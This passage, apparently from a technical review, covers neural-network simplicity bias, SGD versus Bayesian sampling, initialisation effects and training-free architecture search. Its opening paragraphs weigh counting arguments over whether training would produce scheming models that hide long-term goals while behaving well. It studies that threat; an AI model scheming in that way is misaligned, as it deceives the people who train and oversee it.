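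Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024, on the AI Optimists blog, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but one that overfits can do anything on them, so there are more ways to overfit. They give the example of a network trained on 992 problems of adding two four-digit numbers. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, there are about 10^(430 million) possible functions. Almost all the functions that fit the 992 training problems get nearly all the others wrong, yet trained networks do generalise to new problems.

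Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while scoring below 53% on a test where chance is 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to outcomes when we know no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

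Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that we should count parameters or algorithms rather than functions. The parallel with overfitting then fails. If we count functions, a typical network that fits the training data should do no better than chance on new inputs. Counting weights instead gives P(f), and the typical binary network that fits 600 handwritten digits scores 75%, where chance would give 10%. Equal probability over weights is also less arbitrary than equal probability over functions, since engineers draw the starting weights from such a distribution.

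But the reply also means that the argument for scheming has to establish more than the number of possible goals, because the volume of weights behind each goal matters as much. Suppose schemers could have any of a million long-term goals, and that specifying one takes 20 more bits than specifying the goal of a well-behaved model. If the volume halves with each extra bit, as P(f) roughly does in the small experiments, the million schemers together occupy about the same volume as the one well-behaved model, so the variety of their goals gives them no advantage.

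Carlsmith discusses an argument that training could favour schemers because a schemer can have almost any goal, and some of those goals might be simpler than good behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is highly ambiguous here, and that the known biases of networks work against schemers. They argue that a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, while networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input does. De Palma and colleagues showed that random ReLU networks have this preference when the inputs are strings of bits. That is weak evidence about large trained models, though, because a language model often has to change its answer completely when one word in the question changes.

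Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a looser version of the argument more compelling. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same loose argument once made overfitting look likely. But researchers can now point to a measured reason why the overfitting prediction failed, which is that randomly drawn weights produce some functions far more often than others. Nobody has a similar measurement for goals. The experiments on random networks use bit strings, small images and short token sequences, and none involves anything resembling a goal.

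Even a reliable estimate of the volumes would not be enough to predict what training produces, because gradient descent can favour networks that random sampling rarely finds, as it did with the 16 digits. A feasible first step would be to apply Scherlis and Belrose's method to a model deliberately trained to scheme and to a well-behaved model with the same training performance. This would compare only one neighbourhood of each kind, whereas the counting argument depends on the total volume over all possible goals.

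## Does training preserve the bias a network starts with?

Guess-and-check shows what the prior over functions can do alone, but practitioners train networks by gradient descent. The prior matters in practice only if it still affects which function training finds. Gradient descent might find each function that fits the training data about as often as guess-and-check would, or it might add biases strong enough to outweigh the prior.

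### Training the same network a million times

Valle Pérez and colleagues reported early signs of agreement in 2018. On a small yes-or-no table, two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached individual functions about as often as random sampling did, with some divergence. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to images. For each function f that fits a training set S, they compared two probabilities:

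P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), the probability that guess-and-check returns f

P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD ends at f if it starts from random weights and stops once the network labels all of S correctly

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden ReLU layers of 1024 neurons to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by the labels it gave 100 test images, and by that count about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions fit the training set. They trained the network a million times, each time from fresh random weights, and counted how often each function came up.

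Guess-and-check would take too long with 10,000 images, so they used the infinite-width Gaussian process instead. They coded the two classes as −1 and 1 and trained with squared error, because the Gaussian process then has an exact formula for its outputs on the test images. They drew a million samples of these outputs and kept only their signs.

SGD and Gaussian process sampling mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process results. Under either method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and the two methods usually gave a common function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data would make three errors or fewer only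 about once in 10²⁵ draws.

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks trained on clothing images, for a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and with several other optimisers. The agreement was closer with more training data.

The approximations limit what this proves. The Gaussian process had to produce outputs close to −1 or 1 on the training images, whereas guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign. This stricter condition keeps training images away from the decision boundary, which is part of what gradient descent added in Peleg and Hein's experiments. That may help to explain why SGD matched random sampling here but clearly beat it on their 16 digits. There is no exact formula for cross-entropy, the more common loss. Mingard and colleagues used a further approximation for it and calculated P_B only for functions that the optimiser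 had found, so these comparisons cannot show which functions random sampling favours but the optimiser does not find.

Training settings also affect the error, but P_B does not depend on them. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy, the error on the digits was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. That is reasonable when explaining why the error is near 2% rather than 50%, but an engineer would care about an error that more than doubles.

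The proposed explanation for the agreement is that a function that fills a large volume of weight space probably also has a large basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, other influences on the basins should matter less. If so, the agreement should be weaker when the bias is weaker, and it was in an experiment with 20% of the training labels randomised. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process results but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The optimiser's error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

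### Changing the prior and then training

Agreement between two distributions does not show that the prior causes good generalisation. A more direct test is to change the prior and see what training then finds. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this with the ten-layer tanh networks on seven binary inputs in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the 2025 paper. With random weights, these networks almost always compute complex functions at weight scale 8, but not at weight scale 1.

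They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1000 random starts for each target table. On simple targets, the network with weight scale 8 made far more test errors than the one with scale 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. At scale 1, the most common result was simpler than the target, while at scale 8 the results were typically more complex.

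Another test measured the complexity of 10,000 networks at each scale, all trained on 100 rows. For the target used, every scale-8 solution had a complexity score of about 70 or higher, and every scale-1 solution had a score of about 70 or lower. Both kinds fit the same rows, so the training data alone did not determine which kind a network found.

Bayes' rule then gives a prediction of the trained result. Let ε(f) be the share of all rows on which f disagrees with the target. A function fits m randomly chosen rows with probability (1 − ε(f))ᵐ, called its likelihood, so on average over training sets

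P(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))ᵐ / P(S)

Suppose the target is the thousandth most common table under the prior, with probability about 0.001%, and the tenth most common table, at about 0.1%, disagrees with it on 10% of rows. With 32 training rows, the wrong table fits them all with probability 0.9³², or 3.4%. Multiplying this by its prior gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the target's 10⁻⁵. With 64 rows, the wrong table fits with probability 0.12% and the product drops to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the target is now more probable. A prior that favours simpler tables can therefore mislead a learner with few examples, and more data corrects the error.

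Summing this formula over all 2¹²⁸ tables is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the tables by complexity. For each complexity K, they multiplied its prior probability, P(K), by the average likelihood of the five most accurate tables they knew of at that complexity. The likelihood depends only on the target, and the prior only on the network. The product closely matched the complexities that trained networks reached, across three targets, several training set sizes and both weight scales. Using one table or 50 instead of five made little difference. But choosing the most accurate tables relies on a guess about how the full sum behaves, and the method predicts only the complexity of the table that training finds, not which table it is.

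Teney and colleagues showed that a network's initial bias can also hurt generalisation. They trained networks to decide whether the remainder after dividing a sum of whole numbers by M fell in the lower part of its range. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and did not generalise. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions when Teney and colleagues scaled up the signal entering the activation, which makes the functions computed by randomly initialised networks more complex. The best scale was larger for more complex tasks.

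### When training forgets the starting scale

Mingard and colleagues also found that tanh networks did worse on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with larger weight scales and greater depth. They trained the networks with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and stopped when they first reached perfect training accuracy. Later work by Das and colleagues suggests that this kind of training preserves the influence of the starting weights unusually well.

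In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten random seeds for each. They measured initialisation memory as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points before rounding. Training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale.

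With the same learning rate and number of passes, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for its variant AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimiser. Training with SGD for 5000 passes instead of 300 left its spread almost unchanged. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe had a spread of 0.0 points and reached 94.2% accuracy, the best in the study. It used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, altered copies of the images and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

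To explain this, Das and colleagues use a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is abx. Suppose the target is y. With learning rate η, a step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, where g = 2x(abx − y). Writing D for a² − b², the terms proportional to η cancel, leaving

D after the step = D × (1 − η²g²)

With very small steps, D hardly changes, so the trained weights retain information about their initial values. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies D by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step. When η is small, this shrinks D much faster than a change proportional to η² would. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which breaks the cancellation and also lets D change in proportion to η.

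Das and colleagues conclude that forgetting should be measured by a total over all training steps, not by the number of passes through the data. They propose the sum of η² divided by the batch size for plain SGD, λ times the sum of η for weight decay, and the sum of η for adaptive methods such as Adam. The table gives the totals for five SGD runs, ignoring the gradual reduction of the learning rate during training.

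| SGD settings | Total | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.001, batch 128, 300 passes | 0.0007 (plain SGD) | 26.5 points |
| Rate 0.001, batch 128, 5000 passes | 0.012 (plain SGD) | about 26 points |
| Rate 0.01, batch 16, 300 passes | 4.7 (plain SGD) | 9.7 points |
| Rate 0.01, batch 128, weight decay 0.001 | 0.94 (weight decay) | 17.4 points |
| Rate 0.01, batch 128, weight decay 0.005 | 4.7 (weight decay) | under 1 point |

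The totals explain why 5000 passes made no difference, but they come from very simple models. Das and colleagues present them as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about real networks. All of their experiments used residual networks on CIFAR-10, most with batch normalisation.

### Forgetting the scale is not forgetting the prior

Das and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map. Their experiment does not separate these two sources, because changing the weight scale hardly changes the prior P(f) in these networks. In a standard residual network, batch normalisation follows every convolution and divides out the scale of its weights. The scale of the final layer only multiplies the output. The same random draw therefore gives an image the same label at scale 0.1 as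 at scale 2.5, so P(f) is the same at both ends of the sweep.

The scale of the initial weights does change how fast the network learns. If a normalised layer has weights c times as large, its output stays the same but its gradient is c times smaller, so an SGD step is c² times smaller relative to the weights. Between scales 0.1 and 2.5, c is 25, so SGD initially changes the larger weights 625 times more slowly in relative terms. Das and colleagues found that SGD needed many more passes to fit the training labels at large scales, while Adam, which corrects for the size of the gradient, needed about the same number at every scale. Weight decay restores the speed by shrinking large weights back to a common size.

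This makes the 26.5-point spread stronger evidence against the idea that SGD samples from the prior. Guess-and-check would have the same test accuracy at every scale, since it depends only on P(f). SGD reached 85.0% test accuracy from one scale and 58.6% from another, with nearly perfect training accuracy both times. The difference must come from training, and it is too large to be a second-order effect.

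The zero spread under the tuned recipe shows only that the recipe removes the effect of the starting scale. Every run used the same architecture, so the architecture's bias could have contributed equally to all of them. The two-weight network can also reach the same function from different starts. If the target is ab = 1, tiny steps take a start at a = b = 0.1 to a = b = 1, and a start at a = 3, b = 0 to about a = 3.02, b = 0.33. The final weights still depend on the starting weights, although both networks compute the same function.

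In a tanh network without normalisation, the scale of the weights changes the prior, as it did in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. Weight decay could therefore do more than remove the influence of the initial weights. By shrinking the weights, it could move a chaotic network towards the ordered regime, where simple functions are far more common. Training would still depend on the parameter-function map, but it would change which part of the map the network occupies.

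### Starting from a complicated function

Another way to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the starting weights is to keep the architecture and start from unusual weights. In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) first trained a ReLU network to reproduce a rapid sine wave, then trained it on a few points from a wave ten times slower. A ReLU network with ordinary random weights learned the slow wave. The pretrained network fitted the points but was badly wrong between them, because it kept the fast wave and added the slow one to it.

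Ramasinghe and colleagues also pretrained nine image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels before training them on the correct ones. All reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy was lower than that of the same networks trained from random weights, by between 6 percentage points for DenseNet and 37 for ConvMixer. They concluded that ReLU networks generalise well because random initial weights make them start with low-frequency functions.

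Teney and colleagues dispute this reading. They argue that the architecture influences the complexity of both the untrained and the trained network, and that the first does not cause the second. The architecture makes simple functions easy to find, whether by random sampling or by gradient descent. The same network can represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights.

To test this, they pretrained ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency waves and then trained them on lower-frequency waves running in another direction. Early on, the tanh networks kept much more of the high frequencies. The ReLU networks kept some at first but eventually lost them all. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer before the second stage removed the effect in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks, whose complexity depends partly on the size of the weights. Teney and colleagues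 suggest that Ramasinghe and colleagues did not train for long enough.

That explanation is doubtful for the sine-wave experiment. The fast wave repeats every 0.2 units and the training points are 1 unit apart, so at those points it is indistinguishable from a constant. Once the network fits the points, the gradient is zero, so longer training without regularisation should not remove the wave. The optimiser may matter too. Ramasinghe and colleagues used SGD, while Teney and colleagues used Adam in their other experiments with networks of this kind. In Das and colleagues' experiments, the memory was still present after 5000 passes with SGD, but most of it was gone within 300 with Adam.

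Teney and colleagues write that their test disproves the causal claim, but their supplement calls the results preliminary and gives no accuracy figures. Both sides appear to be partly right. The starting point is a cause, because changing it alone can change the result. But the ordinary starting point is a random draw from the architecture's prior, so in normal training both favour the same kind of function. The test does show that a ReLU network can return to simple functions from an unusual start, so its bias comes from the parameter-function map as well as from the starting point.

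The shuffled-label result is harder to interpret because memorising random labels probably enlarges the weights as well as making the function more complicated. In normalised networks, larger weights slow SGD down. This slowdown is behind the 26.5-point spread, and it could also cause part of the loss in accuracy here.

### Where feature learning leaves the fixed kernel behind

Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process in place of guess-and-check. Its kernel, the set of similarities between inputs that the correlation map determines, is fixed. Real networks can change these similarities as they train, so that inputs that matter in the same way for the task become more alike. Mingard and colleagues (2023) state that their methods are unlikely to explain how this process, called feature learning, improves generalisation.

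Feature learning does not require gradient descent. Helias and colleagues derive the most probable kernel for a network with one hidden layer given its training data, and recover the infinite-width kernel only when they drop the terms that involve the data. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) proves that, for Bayesian networks, the most probable kernel given the data differs from the infinite-width one unless all the training labels are zero. The most probable kernel is a compromise between how common a kernel is among random networks and how well it fits the labels. Guess-and-check on a finite-width network could therefore also select useful features. So feature learning breaks the fixed-kernel approximation, but a finite network's prior over functions may still account for some of that learning.

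How much this matters depends on the task. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks with their neural tangent kernels, which describe training when the features stay fixed. One task used staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term builds on the one before, and another used functions that depend on only a few directions in the input. On both tasks, beyond about 1000 training examples, the networks had errors orders of magnitude smaller than the kernels did. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network performed about as well as its kernel until about 10,000 examples.

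SGD and the Gaussian process matched closely on sorting digits into even and odd with 10,000 images, a task where a fixed kernel already has an error rate below 2%. This result gives little reason to expect a match on a staircase function, where a fixed kernel needs far more data than a trained network.

We cannot tell how much feature learning helps a network from how much of it occurs. Göring and colleagues measured how far the kernel moved during training with correct labels and with shuffled ones. On CIFAR-10 it moved about as much in both cases, although no network can generalise from shuffled labels. On staircase functions it moved more with correct labels, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed that difference and hardly changed the test error.

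## Can performance be predicted from an untrained network?

If the prior over functions partly survives training, an untrained network's properties should help predict how well it will perform once trained. With good predictions, an engineer with a thousand candidate designs could skip most of the training runs. Some researchers measure the complexity of the functions an architecture computes at random initialisation and ask whether it suits the task. Others compute a quick score on each untrained network and rank the candidates by it, usually without asking which functions the networks are biased towards.

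### Does the initial complexity have to match the task?

On Teney and colleagues' modular sums, ReLU networks generalised only on the easiest version, M = 10. Learning M = 7 and M = 4 required other activations with a suitable multiplier in front of them. The best multiplier was larger for the harder versions, and so was the initial complexity it produced.

This is prediction only in a weak sense, because Teney and colleagues trained networks at many multipliers and then looked for the best one, instead of measuring the target's complexity and choosing the multiplier in advance. Some activations also failed at every multiplier, and they conclude that matching the target's complexity helps but is not enough.

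In the second experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of uniform colour. The target was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with both the digit's value and the strength of the colour, so a network could fit the training data by reading the colour, which takes a simple linear rule, or by recognising the digit, which takes a much more complex one. Researchers call reliance on the simpler rule shortcut learning. Two test sets, one with random colours and the other with random digits, showed which rule a network had learned.

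With small multipliers, the networks mostly learned the colour. Accuracy on the digit was best at an intermediate multiplier and fell at larger ones. It fell fastest with sine activations, whose initial complexity also rose fastest. Teney and colleagues did measure complexity at initialisation here, and it varied with what the networks learned. But the right complexity depended on which rule the designer wanted the network to learn, and the training images were consistent with both rules.

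### Learning an activation function for each task

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, some of the same researchers let an algorithm choose the bias. They described an activation function by its heights at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the activation held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the activation to lower the error on data the inner loop had not used. Each repetition used new random weights and a new split of the data. Anyone can reuse the resulting activation function in an ordinary training run.

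| Task | Effect of the learned activation |
|---|---|
| Classifying images (four standard datasets) | almost no gain over ReLU |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | clear gains |
| Classifying rows of a table (16 datasets) | closed the gap between plain networks and decision trees |
| Images with a shortcut | different activations steered networks to different features |
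| Arithmetic tasks where networks generalise long after fitting the training data | could remove the delay |

On the image classification tasks, a search that started from ReLU ended very close to GELU. A search that started from a flat line found wave-like functions that did about as well. Human designers seem to have found one good solution for this kind of data by trial and error, though not the only one.

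The second row is the best-controlled comparison, because it uses the same images and classes as the first and changes only the form of the answer. Accuracy rose with the complexity of the trained network when the network output a number, but not when it chose a class. A suggested explanation for tables is that a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. But the best complexity differed from table to table, and ReLU did quite well on some of them, so knowing that the data come from a table is not enough to predict which complexity will work best.

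These measurements were made on trained networks. The complexity score was the total amount by which a network's output moves up and down along a line between two training inputs. The score also did not fully determine accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same complexity.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied the idea to transformers. They replaced the GELU activation and the attention softmax with learned functions, then trained new models from scratch with those functions frozen. On four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task, these models learned two to three times faster than a standard transformer trained at its highest stable learning rate. On the nested task, the standard model fitted its training data but made errors on new problems,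 while the model with learned functions did not make these errors.

When architectures tuned for one task were trained on the others, the benefits rarely carried over, except between close relatives such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the tuned architectures did worse than a standard transformer. For English text and computer code, the gains were small but transferred much better between datasets. A standard transformer therefore seems to be a reasonable compromise for language and a poor choice for arithmetic, a difference that could not have been predicted from the architecture alone.

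### Simplicity explains success only if the targets are simple

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that, because of this dependence on the task, a bias towards simple functions cannot by itself explain why networks generalise.

Classical learning theory connects generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. The capacity of a class measures how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. If a model from a low-capacity class fits a large training set, a theorem guarantees that the fit is unlikely to be luck, whatever the true rule is. Explanations of deep learning, including that of Mingard and colleagues, appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this property to generalisation.

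The two kinds of simplicity don't always occur together. The functions sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, yet the class has infinite capacity, because every labelling of suitably placed points is produced by some value of α. A small class of only complicated functions has low capacity and gets the full guarantee. The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it. Lempel-Ziv complexity has this problem because it depends on the order of the rows.

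An explanation based on simple functions therefore also needs the premise that the targets are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to support this premise. The first is to assume that the world is simple, but the success of machine learning is part of the evidence for that assumption, so the assumption can hardly explain the success. The second is to credit the people who collect, sort and label data, since their choices may give datasets simple patterns. The third is to defend the premise separately for each domain. The experiments with learned activations support this last option, because ReLU's bias suits labelled photographs but not many tables and arithmetic rules.

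The objection is weaker against the bound based on P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training set, because that bound is a theorem about individual predictions and does not involve simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this family are tight only when the prior suits the data, which is again an assumption about the problem. But one can estimate P(S) for a given dataset, and so measure how well the prior suits the data. It is still an open question why ordinary datasets have a high P(S) under ordinary networks.

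### Ranking networks without training them

In neural architecture search, a program proposes network designs, tests them and uses the results to propose better ones. Testing a design normally means training it, and an influential system that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published in 2017 used 800 graphics processors for 28 days. A zero-cost proxy replaces the training with a score computed from one or a few passes through the untrained network.

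Researchers test proxies on benchmarks in which every network has already been trained, so its true accuracy is known. NAS-Bench-201 contains 15,625 small convolutional networks, one for each way of assigning five possible operations to six connections. NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,624 networks with more varied wiring. The 32,768 networks in the size space of NATS-Bench share the same wiring and differ only in layer width.

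Two statistics measure how well the proxy's ranking agrees with the true one, and both run from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.5 means the proxy orders 75% of pairs correctly.

### One proxy worked through

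In *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2021) proposed a score, often called NASWOT, that later work still uses as a reference point. The score relies on the fact that each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. An image's code is a string with a 1 for every unit that passes its input on and a 0 for every other unit. Two images with the same code lie in a region of the input space where the network is a single linear function, and Mellor and colleagues reasoned that such images would be hard to separate through training.

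Suppose a network has four ReLU units and three images produce the codes 1100, 1010 and 0101. Each entry in the matrix is the number of units on which two codes agree.

| | 1100 | 1010 | 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1010 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0101 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The score is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. Here the determinant is 4 × 16 − 2 × 8 − 2 × 8 = 32, so the score is ln 32 ≈ 3.47. If the third image also had the code 1100, the first and third rows would be the same, so the determinant would be 0 and the score would be minus infinity. A high score therefore means the network gives different images clearly different codes.

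Later papers often describe this score wrongly. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that it counts the linear regions of the input space, and *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that it analyses the conditioning of the neural tangent kernel. The published score does neither. A 2020 preprint by Mellor and colleagues used a different score, based on the correlation across images of the network's Jacobians (its rates of change with respect to the input). Mohamed Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the preprint's score in *Zerocost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, and benchmarks now list it as "jacov", separately from the published score, "nwot".

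Two images' codes differ at each unit whose total is positive for one image and negative for the other. The share of such units shrinks as the images' representations become more alike. The score therefore falls as depth makes inputs more alike, the process that the correlation map describes and that makes deep ReLU functions nearly constant. Among networks of equal size, the score is higher for those whose random functions vary more.

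Size matters as well. If every pair of N images agrees on a share x of the network's A units, the logarithm of the determinant is

N ln A + (N − 1) ln(1 − x) + ln(1 + (N − 1)x)

With the 128 images that Mellor and colleagues used, doubling the number of units raises the score by about 89, while raising the agreement between codes from a half to three quarters lowers it by about 88. Having more units can therefore offset the effect of similar codes. In NAS-Bench-201 every convolution has its own ReLU, so networks with more convolutions have more units and more weights.

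The score is computed without labels. When Mellor and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, the general ranking of ten architectures changed little. They concluded that the score measures a property of the architecture rather than the data.

On NAS-Bench-201, τ was 0.57 for CIFAR-10 and 0.61 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It was 0.29 on NAS-Bench-101, 0.22 on networks from another search space, and 0.18 on the size space with CIFAR-100. Even so, picking the highest-scoring of 100 random networks from NAS-Bench-201 took 30 seconds and averaged 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single random pick averaged 86.6%, and the best of the 100 averaged 93.8%. The accuracy of random picks varied widely, so much of the gain probably came from avoiding the bad ones.

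### How well do proxies work now?

The easiest proxy for performance is the number of weights in the network. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* reports that existing proxies do not consistently beat this count or the number of arithmetic operations. The two counts are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.996 on NAS-Bench-201.

In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 existing methods and re-ran nearly all of them under one protocol. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation was 0.742 for the score of Mellor and colleagues and 0.753 for the number of weights. On the other two datasets, the score of Mellor and colleagues had the higher correlation. The table gives averages over datasets for a few methods, including the paper's own CoRA-Rank and CoRA-Refine. Synflow measures how strongly a signal flows through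 the weights, and MeCo takes a single pass through the network.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 (wiring varies) | NATS-Bench (width varies) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Synflow | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| MeCo | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CoRA-Rank, five proxies combined | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| CoRA-Refine, the same plus brief training | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy reliably beats the number of weights on both kinds of space. Their figures for MeCo look better than that, but they also tested a second wiring benchmark and one with several vision tasks, and every earlier method dropped sharply on at least one of the four benchmarks. Even the strongest combinations of proxies fell to between 0.55 and 0.61 on at least one. CoRA-Rank itself does worse than counting weights when only the width varies, because its other components dilute the useful signal.

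Different studies also report different correlations for the same proxy on the same benchmark. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues report 0.80 for the operation count, and Yang and colleagues report 0.75. For Zen-score, a proxy designed to estimate a network's complexity, they report 0.10 and 0.39 respectively. Some papers rank networks by validation accuracy and others by test accuracy, and some use only a sample of the networks. Gaps of a few hundredths between proxies in different papers therefore mean little.

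Proxies have performed worst outside image tasks. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) reports that Abdelfattah and colleagues found much weaker correlations on recurrent language models and speech recognition. In 2026, Yang and colleagues found that both of their methods were still weak on recurrent language models.

### A good ranking can still miss the best networks

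A proxy can correlate well with accuracy over a whole benchmark by separating poor networks from decent ones, but someone searching for a network needs to find the best ones. In *ZAPS*, Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026) counted how many of the 200 networks that each proxy ranked highest on NAS-Bench-201 were in the true top 100 for CIFAR-10.

Of 13 proxies, whose Spearman correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.78, Mellor and colleagues' score had the highest correlation. Yet its top 200 networks included none of the true top 100, whereas 200 networks picked at random would include one or two. Synflow had a lower correlation, but its top 200 included 22. The failure of Mellor and colleagues' score was limited, though, because the best network in its top 200 was within 1% of the best accuracy available.

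Combining proxies naively made things worse. Multiplying the ranks from all 13 found none of the top 100, and neither did adding the ranks from three recommended proxies. Touayouch and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because proxies that measure nearly the same thing share errors, and adding them reinforces those errors instead of averaging them out.

The methods that do best involve some training. Touayouch and colleagues trained 200 networks, chosen in stages by a model that learned from both proxy scores and wiring, and found 52 of the top 100. The same method found 31 without the proxies, so the proxies carry information that the model does not learn quickly from the wiring alone. *FENAS* (Mao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined four proxies using the accuracies of only 78 trained networks. It reached a τ of 0.695 on NAS-Bench-201, against 0.61 for the best predictor that learns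 from the wiring. On NAS-Bench-101, where wiring varies more, the two strongest wiring-based predictors were ahead. With the fewest trained networks, the best of them reached 0.679, against 0.616 for the combined proxies, which still beat two weaker wiring-based predictors.

CoRA-Refine trains 6.4% of the networks for 15% of the usual time, which takes about 1% of the computing needed to train them all fully. For NAS-Bench-201, this is still equivalent to 150 complete training runs. Yang and colleagues justify it by noting that no measurement at initialisation can show how learning will go.

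### Why the two approaches measure different things

A score that ignores the labels ranks architectures the same way for every task with the same inputs. The modular sums show why this must sometimes fail. The versions with M = 10 and M = 4 have identical inputs, but ReLU networks can solve only the first, while a Gaussian network with a large multiplier does better on the harder version than on the easier one. If the true order of these two architectures reverses between the tasks, any label-free score will rank them wrongly on one of them. The same applies to the Fourier and Lempel-Ziv scores of random functions, which measure how complex an architecture's functions tend to be but not how complex the target is.

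Zero-cost proxies avoid this problem on the usual benchmarks because the tasks are so alike. Nearly all of them involve small natural photographs, and the networks in one benchmark share an activation function and overall layout, so the parts that change the prior over functions most hardly vary. The networks differ instead in size and in how easily gradients pass through them, and most proxies measure some mixture of the two. Zhou and colleagues propose a proxy that does this explicitly. It feeds the network random noise with random labels, then combines the variety of its internal signals with a measure of how evenly its gradients are spread. They aimed to measure trainability, which is weak evidence of whether a trained network will reach the right functions.

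### A predictor that uses the labels

P(S), which statisticians call the marginal likelihood and use to compare models, does depend on the labels. A random function has a 25% chance of labelling two unrelated examples correctly. For a ReLU network that gives 96% of inputs to one class, the chance is 4% if the examples belong to opposite classes. If they belong to the same class, it is (0.96² + 0.04²)/2, or 46%, since the network is equally likely to favour either class. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher for the random function on the first pair and for the ReLU network on the second.

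In the infinite-width limit, there is an exact formula if the labels y are numbers and K is the matrix of covariances between the network's outputs at the m training inputs:

ln P(S) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ ln det K − (m/2) ln 2π

For numerical labels, P(S) is a probability density. The first term is better when inputs that the network treats as similar have similar labels. The second penalises flexibility, because a prior spread over many possible labellings gives less probability to each one.

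The score of Mellor and colleagues is also the log-determinant of a matrix of similarities between inputs, though not of K itself. It has the opposite sign from the penalty and no term for the labels. At its extreme, it would favour a network that treats all inputs as unrelated, as a random function does. The score may help flag networks in a benchmark that are so degenerate they cannot tell images apart, but it does not measure how well a prior suits a task.

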